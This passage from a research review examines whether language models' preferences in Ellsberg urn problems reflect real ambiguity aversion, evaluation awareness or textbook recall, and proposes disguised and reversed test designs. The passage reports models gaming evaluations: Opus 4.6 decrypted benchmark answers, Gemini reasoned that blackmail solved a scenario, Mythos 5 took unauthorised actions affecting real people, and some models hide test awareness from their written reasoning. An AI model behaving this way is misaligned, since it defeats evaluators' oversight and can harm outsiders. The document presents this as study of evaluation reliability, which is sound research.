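| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | audit transcripts in which internal signals tied awareness to a choice |
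| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | the same |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | the same |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | the same |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a broader category, metagaming, which it defines as written reasoning about how the model's work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Metagaming becomes "oversight gaming" if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. A model that wrote "the grader probably prefers the safe urn" would be metagaming. If it then chose the known urn for that reason, it would be oversight gaming, because the choice would no longer measure its attitude to ambiguity. The card lists evaluation awareness among the limits on OpenAI's evidence that Astra is well aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend.

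*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case, reported by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model so often stated that it was being tested. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The refusal leaves open whether the model behaved better in the tests than it would have elsewhere. Apollo could not tell, and an experimenter who finds "this is probably a test" in a model's reasoning about urns would have the same problem.

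### Why silence does not show unawareness

A model that answers an urn question without mentioning a test may still have noticed that it was being tested. The answer format often prevents it from saying so, for example when the prompt asks for only the text of one option. Apollo found that models without a separate reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them.

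Models that reason in writing can increasingly control what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models the company has tested at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 describes that model's awareness of tests as significant and "not always verbalized".

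A model may talk more about tests without having become better at noticing them. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about tests than Opus 4.6 did. According to the summary of the Mythos Preview card in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for test awareness without asking the model about it. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Heidari and colleagues fed six open-weight models 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations for the evaluator prompts from those for the real-user prompts. The result is a direction, called a linear probe, and a new prompt is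 scored by how far its activations lie along that direction.

The researchers then used the probes to separate real chat messages from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. In every model, at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes the probes look better than they are, since some layers did worse than chance, but a probe pointing in a random direction did not do as well as the best layer. The six models included Qwen3-8B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, both of which Tak and colleagues also studied.

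The same models rarely mentioned a test. Another AI model read 3,000 answers from each and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Prompts with more test-like activations did not reliably lead to more mentions of a test. The strongest rank correlation was below 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, and for most of the models a random direction correlated as strongly. The models may notice tests without mentioning them, but the probe may also respond to something other than awareness, such as the neat phrasing of benchmark questions.

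Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found a similar signal in Llama 3.3 70B. Their chosen probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 on short texts from testing and real use, compared with 0.58 for a rule based only on text length. It classed all the prompts in one insider-trading test as test-like, but only 37% of those in a test called AI Liar, which describes more realistic situations in fewer words. It also wrongly classed some questions from real users as test-like because they resembled the maths problems in benchmarks.

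A probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To check whether it does, researchers steer the model along the probe's direction while it writes, as Tak and colleagues steered models towards sadness. When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards "evaluator", remarks about tests became more common, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This result doesn't show that steering changed how the models handled the questions.

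To look for a change in performance, Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on purpose on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore it. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The best of a set of more specific internal features, several of them related to deception or tests, recovered 25%, which would bring accuracy to about 26%. Adding a line to the prompt that presented the situation as real use recovered 83%, for an accuracy of about 51%.

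One control feature, for Japanese emoticons, recovered about 22%, almost as much as the best relevant feature. Some of the effect may therefore have come from disturbing the model at all, regardless of what the feature represented. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite better evidence from several other experiments, including some in Anthropic's system cards, in which strengthening or removing a direction related to awareness changed how models behaved in safety tests. An urn experiment that used steering would also need a control like the emoticon feature.

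### What changes when a model knows

The most useful evidence about behaviour for the urn question comes from an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models were working on long tasks when they ran into a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle, and the researchers measured how often the models responded well. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching.

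Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the rate a lot, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved it in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning also tended to have the largest gaps between tests and real use.

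An average can stay the same when changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model responds well in 70% of runs. When it is told that it is in a test, it guesses one purpose in half of the runs and responds well in 90% of them, and guesses another purpose in the other half and responds well in 50% of them. The overall rate is still 70%, although the announcement affected every run. Hsu and Arnesen's result is therefore compatible with a strong effect of awareness, as long as the models don't all guess the same purpose.

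*The Evaluative Other*, an essay by Gravity7, quotes Google DeepMind researchers who placed Gemini in artificial scenarios. Recognising that a scenario was artificial did not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour, because the effect "depends on what the model thinks the environment is for". Gemini acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a test of skill, and in one case it reasoned that blackmailing a character was the puzzle's solution. The essay also cites a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research with the opposite result, in which reasoning about a test made a model less likely to act covertly.

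Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a capability test that requires models to find obscure facts on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. To do this, the model had to know which test it was taking, not just that it was being tested.

The newest models may respond more to being told plainly that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a programming environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added a sentence at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the added sentence, the rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

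This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence also revealed the test's purpose by saying that the benchmark measures behaviour. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, we would expect this to have an effect even if the mere fact of a test made no difference.

The effect seems smaller on questions with no obviously approved answer, though there is little evidence. The blog experiment *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?* compared prompts that did and did not mention evaluation, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 used about the same number of hedging phrases either way. The model remarked on a possible evaluation in 7 of 150 answers when the prompt was threatening, and never under the neutral or control wording. The hedging result may not carry over to bets, because hedging is a matter of style and a bet is a choice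 between options.

Experts can disagree about the role of test awareness even with full records of what a model did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

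Taken at face value, Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 means that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts. This doesn't settle such disputes because, as cheema objects, the card gives little or no indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The change could be as minor as more careful wording or as serious as a decision not to cheat.

### From safety tests to urns

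A bet on coloured balls would probably score as a test on almost every question in EvalDetectBench. One question is whether a subtly wrong answer would concretely harm anyone, and choosing the wrong imaginary urn would not. Others are whether the request came from a genuine need, and whether anyone will use the output or merely score it. Nguyen and colleagues' finding about benchmark-like maths questions suggests that an urn problem would look like a test even if it came from a real user, such as a student revising for an exam.

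This is an inference, because the benchmark's list of tests contains no bets or ambiguity problems. The high scores on agentic transcripts in Needham's study don't carry over to urn prompts, because those transcripts gave the judge many steps in which to find clues, while an urn prompt is a few sentences long. But the closest equivalents in EvalDetectBench are short exam questions, which the three leading judges nearly always classed as tests.

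It is much harder to predict how noticing the test would change the model's choices. In most safety tests, a model that realises its behaviour is being measured can tell which answer is approved, so it has good reason to avoid a forbidden shortcut. An urn test could have several plausible purposes, and they don't all favour the same urn. Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% therefore can't be used to estimate how much a model's bets would change, and even the direction of the change is uncertain.

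In one respect, test awareness should change a model's bets more easily than its behavior in a safety test. In a safety test, giving up a shortcut may mean failing the task, so awareness has to outweigh whatever drives the model to finish it. A model that rates two urns with equal prizes as equally good loses nothing by switching between them, so even a faint idea of what the tester wants could decide its choice.

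If a model's behavior depends on what it guesses a test is for, test awareness is also hard to separate from textbook recall. The most likely guess about two urns with red and black balls is that somebody is repeating Ellsberg's experiment, and that guess brings the published answer with it. Opus 4.6 had to identify the particular benchmark before it could look up the solutions, and a model facing the urns might similarly identify the experiment and then recall the answer from memory. Bose's named prompts raise the same difficulty.

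The age of the models gives some reason to doubt that test awareness produced the published urn results. Bini and colleagues' leading models are now old, yet their answers were already unanimous. Models have since become better at spotting tests, and in peralice's small comparison only the newest one changed its behaviour much when told about the test. If awareness were the main cause, we would expect the older models to have agreed less. However, an urn problem may look so much like a test that even a model with little skill at spotting tests would notice.

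Researchers also can't measure the effect on urn bets by comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did for safety. Hsu and Arnesen had records of real tasks in which models faced decisions similar to those in the tests, but urn bets have almost no real counterpart. The closest real requests are about suppliers, treatments or investments where some of the odds are missing. A model might answer those differently for reasons unrelated to tests, such as what it knows about suppliers.

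## Disguised problems and problems that reverse the famous answer

If a model prefers known odds only because it recognises Ellsberg's urns, the preference should weaken when it can't recognise them. An experimenter can test this by giving the same problem a different story. An experimenter can also keep the urns but change the bet, so that standard theories of ambiguity aversion no longer predict a preference for the known urn. If a model still chooses that urn, those theories can't explain its choice.

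### Four ways to disguise an urn

Disguises differ in how much of the original problem they leave in place. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| What changes | Example | What a model could still recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Jars of marbles instead of urns of balls | Two containers, 50 of each colour in one, no figures for the other |
| Setting | Two factories, with working and faulty parts as the colours | An even split set against an unknown one |
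| Numbers | A fault rate of 8% instead of 50% | A stated proportion next to a missing one |
| The way uncertainty is conveyed | A list of past deliveries, or the word "likely" | Only that one option is less certain than the other |

The paraphrases in HumanStudy-Bench changed the wording of problems, while PsyAgentBench's invented scenarios and the business versions that Chen, Kirshner and colleagues wrote for ChatGPT changed the setting. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also changed the setting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The prompts never mentioned the game's name, a prison or a crime, and the models chose between blue and yellow for a hundred rounds. But the prompts gave the payoff for every combination of choices.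 Those payoffs define the game, so a model that knew it well could still have recognised it.

Stronger disguises also change more features of the problem. If a model avoids unknown odds with urns but not with deliveries, the delivery version may lack the cue that triggered the textbook answer, or the model's answer may reflect assumptions about deliveries that it doesn't make about urns.

### Two pump factories

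Here is an urn problem with its wording, setting and numbers all changed:

> A workshop needs one pump and can buy it from either of two factories. Inspectors tested Northfield's current batch and found that 8% of the pumps leak. A flood destroyed the test records for Eastgate's batch, and nobody remembers the results. The workshop will receive a pump picked at random from the chosen factory's batch. It earns $900 if the pump works and nothing if it leaks. Which factory should it choose?

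Ellsberg's argument also needs a bet on the other colour. So in a separate conversation, a college that trains repair workers needs a leaking pump for tomorrow's class. The college earns $900 if the pump leaks and nothing if it works. The two factories are the same as before.

The known rate doesn't have to be 50%. Anyone who strictly prefers Northfield both times shows the Ellsberg pattern, because Eastgate's expected leak rate can't be both above and below 8%.

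However, a model has seen a lot of text about manufacturing and may have its own estimate of how often pumps leak. Suppose it is ambiguity averse, follows the maxmin rule, and considers leak rates between 1% and 5% possible for Eastgate. When it needs a working pump, the worst case is that 95% of Eastgate's pumps work, compared with 92% of Northfield's, so it buys from Eastgate. When it needs a leaking pump for the college, the worst case is that only 1% of Eastgate's pumps leak, compared with 8% of Northfield's, so it buys from Northfield. Someone who expects a 3% leak rate at Eastgate and has no attitude to ambiguity would make the same choices. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model's preference for known odds had disappeared when pumps replaced the urns.

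The experimenter can correct for this by asking the model, in other conversations, what leak rate it expects from such a factory, and then using that figure for Northfield. If the answer is 3%, Northfield's pumps work 97% of the time, which is better than Eastgate's worst case of 95%. For the college, Northfield's leak rate of 3% is also better than Eastgate's worst case of 1%, so the same chooser now takes Northfield both times.

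The prompt includes the flood so that Eastgate doesn't seem to be hiding a bad leak rate. Ellsberg experiments can raise a similar suspicion, because somebody else usually knows the odds and the participant doesn't. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Daniel Chen removed this difference in information but left the odds unknown, and people preferred the ambiguous bet. Li and colleagues found no significant effect when they varied who or what set the mix. The evidence on people therefore conflicts, but it is easy to write a prompt in which nobody knows the missing figure.

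A more symmetrical story avoids most of these beliefs. Suppose a joiner needs a left-hand hinge. One maker's crate holds equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand hinges, and nobody has counted the hinges in the other maker's crate. There is little reason to expect more of one kind than the other, and neither kind is a defect that a maker would want to hide. But with two crates, two kinds of hinge and an even split, this story is much closer to Ellsberg's urns than a story about an 8% leak rate is. Disguises that avoid real-world beliefs tend to be easier to recognize, so a careful experiment would use both kinds of story.

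### Odds that a model must infer

The strongest disguise in the table replaces a missing percentage with another sort of information. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested how such a change affects choices between risky options in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models three pairs of gambles that were similar to classic ones but not copied from them. Some prompts stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, while others listed the results of 20 or 100 past plays and left the model to infer them.

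The well-known commercial models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much like an imaginary player who always takes the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. Replacing the stated odds with histories made all of these models choose less like the imaginary player. The change was slight for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. Nearly all models with public weights also shifted a lot, including the reasoning models. People, by contrast, chose more like the imaginary player when they saw histories.

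These results show that a change of format can alter a model's choices considerably, but they do not measure ambiguity aversion, because the models never had to choose between a stated percentage and a history. If an experimenter described Northfield with a percentage and Eastgate with a list of deliveries, a conversational model might prefer one of them because of how it handles lists. Most models also came closer to maximising the average payoff when they had to add a one-sentence explanation. This matters for urn experiments because Bini and colleagues asked for a brief explanation with every answer.

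Records of past trials could test ambiguity aversion with a problem that looks nothing like Ellsberg's. Suppose one machine produced a green light in 15 of 20 trials, and another did so in 75 of 100. Both have a record of 75%, but the shorter record leaves more doubt about the true rate. By a standard statistical method, the shorter record is compatible with true rates from about 51% to 91%, and the longer one with rates from about 65% to 83%. A maxmin chooser using these ranges bets on green with the longer-record machine, because its worst case is a 65% chance of winning, compared with 51% for the other. She also chooses that machine for a bet against green, because its worst case is 17%, compared with 9%.

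Someone who follows probability theory would not strictly prefer the longer record in both bets. If she starts with every rate equally likely, she estimates the chance of green at about 73% after the short record and 75% after the long one, so she takes the long record when betting on green and the short one when betting against it. The two machines replace the two urns, and because both are described by their histories, the format can't explain a preference between them. Length might still matter, since Ge and colleagues found that many models chose more rationally after 100 results than after 20. A control condition that gives both machines 100 results, with different records, would show whether the model can read the long lists.

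### When "likely" has a price

Words such as "likely" also leave a probability vague. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to choose between a stated chance of a prize and a chance described by one of 14 expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely". They varied the stated percentage until a model chose both options equally often, and took that percentage as the probability that the model assigned to the expression.

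Of the related experiments on models, this is the closest to Ellsberg's, because one option has exact odds and the other doesn't. But the method can't separate a model's interpretation of a word from its aversion to vagueness. Suppose a model interprets "likely" as 80%, as people typically do, but would accept odds eight percentage points lower if they were exact. It will be indifferent between a "likely" prize and a stated 72% chance of winning it, and the method will record 72% as the meaning of the word.

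A bet on the opposite event would show whether a model is averse to vagueness or simply treats "likely" as a lower probability. Suppose it would trade a bet on "likely" rain for a stated chance of 72%. If it treats "likely" as 80%, it should put the chance of a dry day at 20% and, with the same aversion to vagueness, trade a bet on a dry day for a stated chance of 12%. The two stated chances would add up to 84%, and the 16 points missing from 100% would measure its aversion. If it simply treats "likely" as 72%, it would trade the opposite bet for a stated chance of 28%, and the total would be 100%.

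Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers in a set of standard lotteries with expressions that the model had treated as roughly equivalent. The estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting changed noticeably, though attitudes to risk were fairly stable for most models. The estimates for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, changed less than those for the small models but were not fully stable. The researchers also rescaled each pair of probabilities to add up to 100%. This is a reasonable way to build a lottery, but it would also remove any shortfall from 100% caused by a dislike of vague odds. For example, if a model valued the two outcomes' expressions at 24% and 60%, rescaling would turn them into about 29% and 71%.

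This instability matters for any disguised urn problem, because a model may choose differently when "8%" becomes "unlikely", even if it treated the two as equivalent in an earlier question. A preference for known odds that persists after rewording is therefore stronger evidence than one that disappears, since a preference can disappear for many reasons other than the model failing to recognize the problem.

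### Games with different payoffs

Researchers can disguise a problem by changing how it looks while keeping the decision the same. They can also keep a famous problem recognisable but change which answer is best. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) used both methods with repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors, renaming the moves and altering the payoffs so that the familiar relations between the moves no longer held. The models had difficulty responding to the new incentives and applying what they knew to the altered games.

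*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a way to score such tests. One version of each game has a new story and the old payoffs, while another has payoffs that no longer reward the usual human behaviour. In a naming game, players normally earn points by choosing the same name, but the altered version rewards them for choosing different ones. If at least 70% of a model's decisions fit the new payoffs, the model counts as following the payoffs. If 30% or fewer do, it counts as following the script, and anything in between counts as mixed.

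Neither game involves ambiguity. A player's best move may also depend on guesses about the other player, which makes mistakes harder to interpret than in a bet on an urn. The difficulty that Georgousis and colleagues found could come from memory of the usual game or from weak reasoning about an unusual one. A study that alters an urn problem needs to check whether the model understands the new bet.

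Changing an urn bet can also make one choice count as a mistake, which neither choice does in Ellsberg's original. In a reversal item, the known urn is the worse choice under the standard theories, or at least never the better one.

### Two balls of the same colour

Jabarian proposed a simple reversal in 2019. The known urn again holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the unknown urn holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mix. The player chooses an urn, draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. She wins if the two balls have the same colour.

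If *p* is the share of red balls, the chance of two reds is *p*² and the chance of two blues is (1 − *p*)². Her chance of winning is therefore

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1/2 + 2(*p* − 1/2)²

The last term is a square, so it can't be negative. The chance of winning is therefore one half when the colours are evenly split and higher for any other mix. With 60 balls of one colour and 40 of the other, the chance is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. With only one colour, she is certain to win. The known urn is evenly split, which is the worst mix for this bet, so the unknown urn is always at least as good.

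Someone who thinks every mix from 0 to 100 red balls is equally likely has about a two-thirds chance of winning with the unknown urn. For a maxmin chooser who considers an even split possible, the unknown urn's worst case is a one-half chance of winning, which ties with the known urn. The experimenter can rule out a tie by adding that the unknown urn holds at least 60 red balls. This raises its worst case to 0.52, so a maxmin chooser also prefers it.

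Many people choose against the theory in this problem. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2023) asked 708 Americans how much several bets with a $3 prize were worth to them, and compared the answers. Accounts of the experiment say that either 55% or 45% of people preferred the known urn. The paper's latest version, dated 30 October 2023, explains both figures.

| Comparison | Share preferring the known urn | Average values |
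|---|---|---|
| One draw from the known urn against two from the unknown urn | 54.9% | $1.18 against $1.01 |
| Two draws from the known urn against two from the unknown urn | 44.6% | $1.10 against $1.01 |

In the bet with one draw, the player names a colour and wins if the ball matches it. In an earlier version, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) gave only the 55% figure, which is why it appears on its own elsewhere. The 45% figure is the right one for the two-ball bet described above, because it compares the same bet on two urns. About half of the 17-cent difference in the table's first row is unrelated to ambiguity, because people valued two draws from the known urn 8.5 cents less than one draw, although both give a 50% chance of winning. The other 8.6 cents is the difference between the two urns.

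Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Some participants also valued two-ball bets on urns with partly known contents. On average, they offered $0.99 for an urn with 40 to 60 red balls, $1.32 for one with 60 to 100, and $2.08 for one with 95 to 100. Most therefore saw that an uneven mix helps, but those who did avoided the fully unknown urn as much as everyone else. Jabarian and Lazarus could not rule out that some people imagined a new mix for the second draw. If the urn held 60% red balls for the first draw and 40% for the second, the chance of a match would be only 0.48. A prompt for a model should state that both balls come from the same urn, with the same contents.

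### Raiffa's coin

Another reversal comes from an argument that Howard Raiffa made against Ellsberg in 1961. Suppose the unknown urn holds green and yellow balls, and a player flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If the urn holds a share *g* of green balls, she wins with probability

*g*/2 + (1 − *g*)/2 = 1/2

If a coin flip decides which of the two colors to bet on, the chance of winning is exactly 50% whatever the urn's mix. Someone who dislikes the unknown urn can therefore always use a coin to get known odds from it.

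Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) tested this argument in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. Players could bet on white from a known urn of 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow from an unknown urn. One group could also let someone else's coin toss choose between green and yellow. The coin bet wins 50% of the time and white wins 49%, so all the standard theories of ambiguity aversion rule out white when the coin bet is available, but allow it when it isn't.

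Some participants first watched two short videos. One explained that the coin bet wins half the time whatever colour comes out of the unknown urn. The other explained that once the coin has landed, the player has a bet with unknown odds. Each participant made one choice, and the table shows how many bet on white.

| | No videos | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Without the coin bet | 45% | 58% |
| With the coin bet | 37% | 23% |

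After the videos, people bet on white more often when the theories allowed it and less often when they didn't, though only the change with the coin bet approached statistical significance. This supports the idea that many people have roughly the standard kind of ambiguity aversion but don't see all its consequences at first. Even so, nearly a quarter took the worse odds after hearing the argument for the coin.

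A smaller experiment in Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang's *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2023) used draws from the unknown urn in place of the coin. Before seeing two balls drawn with replacement, participants had to say how they would bet after each possible result: two greens, two yellows, green then yellow, or yellow then green. If *g* is the share of green balls, the last two results each have probability *g*(1 − *g*). They are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so they work like the two sides of a fair coin.

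A player who plans to bet on white after either mixed result wins 49% of the time in those cases. If she instead bets on green after green-then-yellow and on yellow after yellow-then-green, she wins with probability *g* in one case and 1 − *g* in the other, which averages 50% whatever the mix. Betting on white is worse for every mix that contains both colours, so it violates the standard theories.

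Of the 27 participants, 18 chose a plan that the theories rule out, though with so few people the true share could be from 46% to 83%. The most popular plan, with 13 choices, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after a mixed result. In a follow-up question, 15 of the 17 people who had planned to bet on white after both mixed results said they would also have bet on white without the informative draws. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the same motive probably drives both choices, and that standard ambiguity aversion may not be the best explanation even for Ellsberg's original result.

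An experimenter using this design with a model would have to ask for all four bets in one conversation. Betting on white after only one of the two mixed results does not break the rule, so the experimenter could not detect a forbidden plan from separate conversations. The usual advice for the two-colour bets is the opposite, to use separate conversations so that one bet cannot hedge the other.

### What a model's answer would mean

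The table shows what a model should choose under each explanation, assuming it understands the bets. The coin column uses the version with a 49% chance from the known urn.

| Explanation | Famous urns | Disguised urns | Two-ball bet | Coin on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ambiguity aversion | Known | Known | Unknown, or a tie | Coin |
| Recall of the usual human answer | Known | No steady preference, if the disguise works | Known | Known |
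| Suspicion that the unknown urn is stacked | Known | Known, if the story suggests a trick | Unknown | Coin |
| Equal odds, with ties going to the stated numbers | Known | Known | Unknown | Coin |
| A learned habit of avoiding missing odds | Known | Known | Known | Known, unless the model sees that the coin fixes the odds |

A player who suspects a trick in the two-ball bet need only worry that someone will change the unknown urn's contents between the draws. Removing all the red balls beforehand would guarantee a win, because every pair would match. Even the worst mix for the player, an even split, gives the same chance as the known urn. Using a coin to pick the colour gives similar protection if the coin is tossed after the ball has left the urn.

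If a model chooses the unknown urn in the two-ball bet, it isn't rigidly repeating the textbook answer. This result would not separate standard ambiguity aversion from suspicion or tie-breaking, because all three predict the same choice. It would not fully rule out recall either. In Ellsberg's original bet, a model that expects an even split would calculate a 50% chance of winning from either urn, so a remembered answer could decide its choice. In the two-ball bet, the arithmetic favours the unknown urn and could override the remembered answer. This seems especially likely for reasoning models, because those in Ge and colleagues' experiment followed the average payoff so closely.

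A model's choice of the known urn is also hard to interpret, because the model may be recalling Ellsberg's result or may have miscalculated. The experimenter can check for a miscalculation by asking, in a separate conversation, for the chance of drawing a matching pair from an urn with 60 red and 40 blue balls. But 45% of people valued the known urn more highly in the two-ball bet, and most of them probably weren't recalling a textbook. A model could likewise pick up, from human writing in general, a distaste for vague odds that goes beyond what the theories allow. If that distaste also affected its advice on pumps and medical treatments, it would be a real attitude to ambiguity, though not one that maxmin describes.

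Disguising the reversal item would help separate a general habit of avoiding unknown odds from recall of Ellsberg's problem. Suppose the joiner needs two hinges of the same hand and will take both at random from one crate. The crate with equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand hinges gives him the lowest chance of a matching pair, even if he doesn't put the first hinge back. A model that chooses the known urn when the problem mentions balls, but the uncounted crate when it mentions hinges, is probably responding to Ellsberg's story. A model that chooses the known contents both times, and can do the arithmetic, more likely has the general habit.

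Reversal items also lose value as they become better known. The two-ball experiment has been public since 2022, and its summary includes the result that 55% of people preferred the bet with known odds. A recent model may have learned that result too, so disguising a problem is useful even when it is much less famous than Ellsberg's.

### Dividing a budget

An experimenter can also avoid a famous answer by asking for quantities instead of a choice between two urns. Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times. One account, chosen at random, would pay out its tokens. One of the three had a known one-in-three chance of being chosen, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in an unknown proportion. A computer set new prices at random for every round, so there was no standard answer to remember.

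The Ellsberg pattern can still appear across two rounds. Suppose the prices per token are 1.00 for unknown account X, 1.20 for the known account and 1.50 for unknown account Z. A player buys 30 tokens in X, 40 in the known account and 20 in Z, for a total of 108. Swapping the amounts in X and the known account would have cost 106. She paid extra to have more tokens in the known account, which makes sense only if she thinks X has less than a one-in-three chance. In another round, the prices of X and Z are reversed, and so are the amounts she buys. By the same reasoning, she must now think Z has less than a one-in-three chance. These beliefs can't both be true, because X and Z together have a two-thirds chance.

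Holding equal amounts in X and Z removes the ambiguity, since the payoff is then the same whichever of them the computer chooses. Dembo and colleagues tested a rule that gives a weight α to the unknown account with fewer tokens and 1 − α to the one with more. At α = 0.5, the player treats the two as equally likely and buys more of whichever is cheaper. At α = 0.6, she keeps the amounts equal until one account costs more than 1.5 times as much as the other (0.6 divided by 0.4). The largest price difference she ignores therefore measures how averse she is to ambiguity.

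For people, the best-fitting weights were mostly just above 0.5, which suggests a mild aversion on average. This rule fitted the choices of 43% of people better than a rival rule that treats all three accounts as equally likely, while the rival fitted better for 45%. Neither rule fitted exactly, and only 20 of the 154 people made choices that were perfectly consistent with any stable set of preferences.

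A model could complete the same task with hundreds of budgets. Even if it had learned that people avoid unknown odds, it could not work out from that alone how many tokens to buy at each price, so a regular threshold across many random budgets would be good evidence of an attitude to ambiguity. But a model might also look ambiguity averse because it splits its tokens equally out of habit or to get round numbers. Dembo and colleagues compared their results with those of 168 other people who did the same task knowing that every account had a one-in-three chance, and the same control could be used for models. If a model splits its tokens equally just as often when it is given all the odds, it is doing so out of habit, and only additional equal splits under unknown odds would count as ambiguity aversion.

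## An experiment that could separate the explanations

A disguise, a reversal item or a test announcement, used alone, gives results that fit at least two explanations. Using all three in one experiment on the same model could separate most of the explanations. The illustrative design below takes its parts from published studies, but no published study appears to have combined them. The urn results in the examples are invented.

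### The conditions

In the basic question, the model chooses between $100 for a winning draw from a known urn and $105 for a winning draw from an unknown one. The experimenter asks about each colour in a separate conversation and checks whether the model prefers the known urn for both. A model that would choose the known urn only to break a tie should choose the unknown urn for the extra $5.

The experiment crosses two versions of the question with two kinds of prompt, which gives four cells. The famous version uses Ellsberg's urns. The disguised version uses stories such as the joiner's two crates of left-hand and right-hand hinges, where nobody has counted the hinges in one crate. Half the prompts for each version are plain requests, and the other half begin with a note announcing a test.

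Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, show how to write such notes. They put one of five short texts in front of otherwise identical requests, in English and five Indian languages, and counted how often four models refused. Telling the models that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, while telling them that responses were logged to improve the service raised refusals by 2.5 points. An urn experiment also needs a logging note, to separate the effect of being tested from the effect of being watched.

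The plain request should have no note, as in Garg and colleagues' baseline, rather than one saying that the situation is real. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), telling models "this is a real situation" lowered their average compliance with harmful requests by roughly five points across 35 models, and so did telling them that a grader would assess the response.

Two more conditions add the name of an experiment to the disguised stories. One tells the model it is in a replication of Ellsberg's 1961 experiment. The other wrongly calls the task a replication of an anchoring experiment, which is the control that Bose has yet to run. The last condition uses the two-ball bet with Ellsberg's urns as a reversal item. The player wins if both balls have the same colour.

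In every condition, each option should appear first and second equally often. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that swapping the order of the two actions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 points, although the wording and payoffs stayed the same. Labels can matter as much. Lin's review of psychological research on language models, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), describes a study in which changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this in one set of games by calling the actions Circle and Square and assigning the two names at random.

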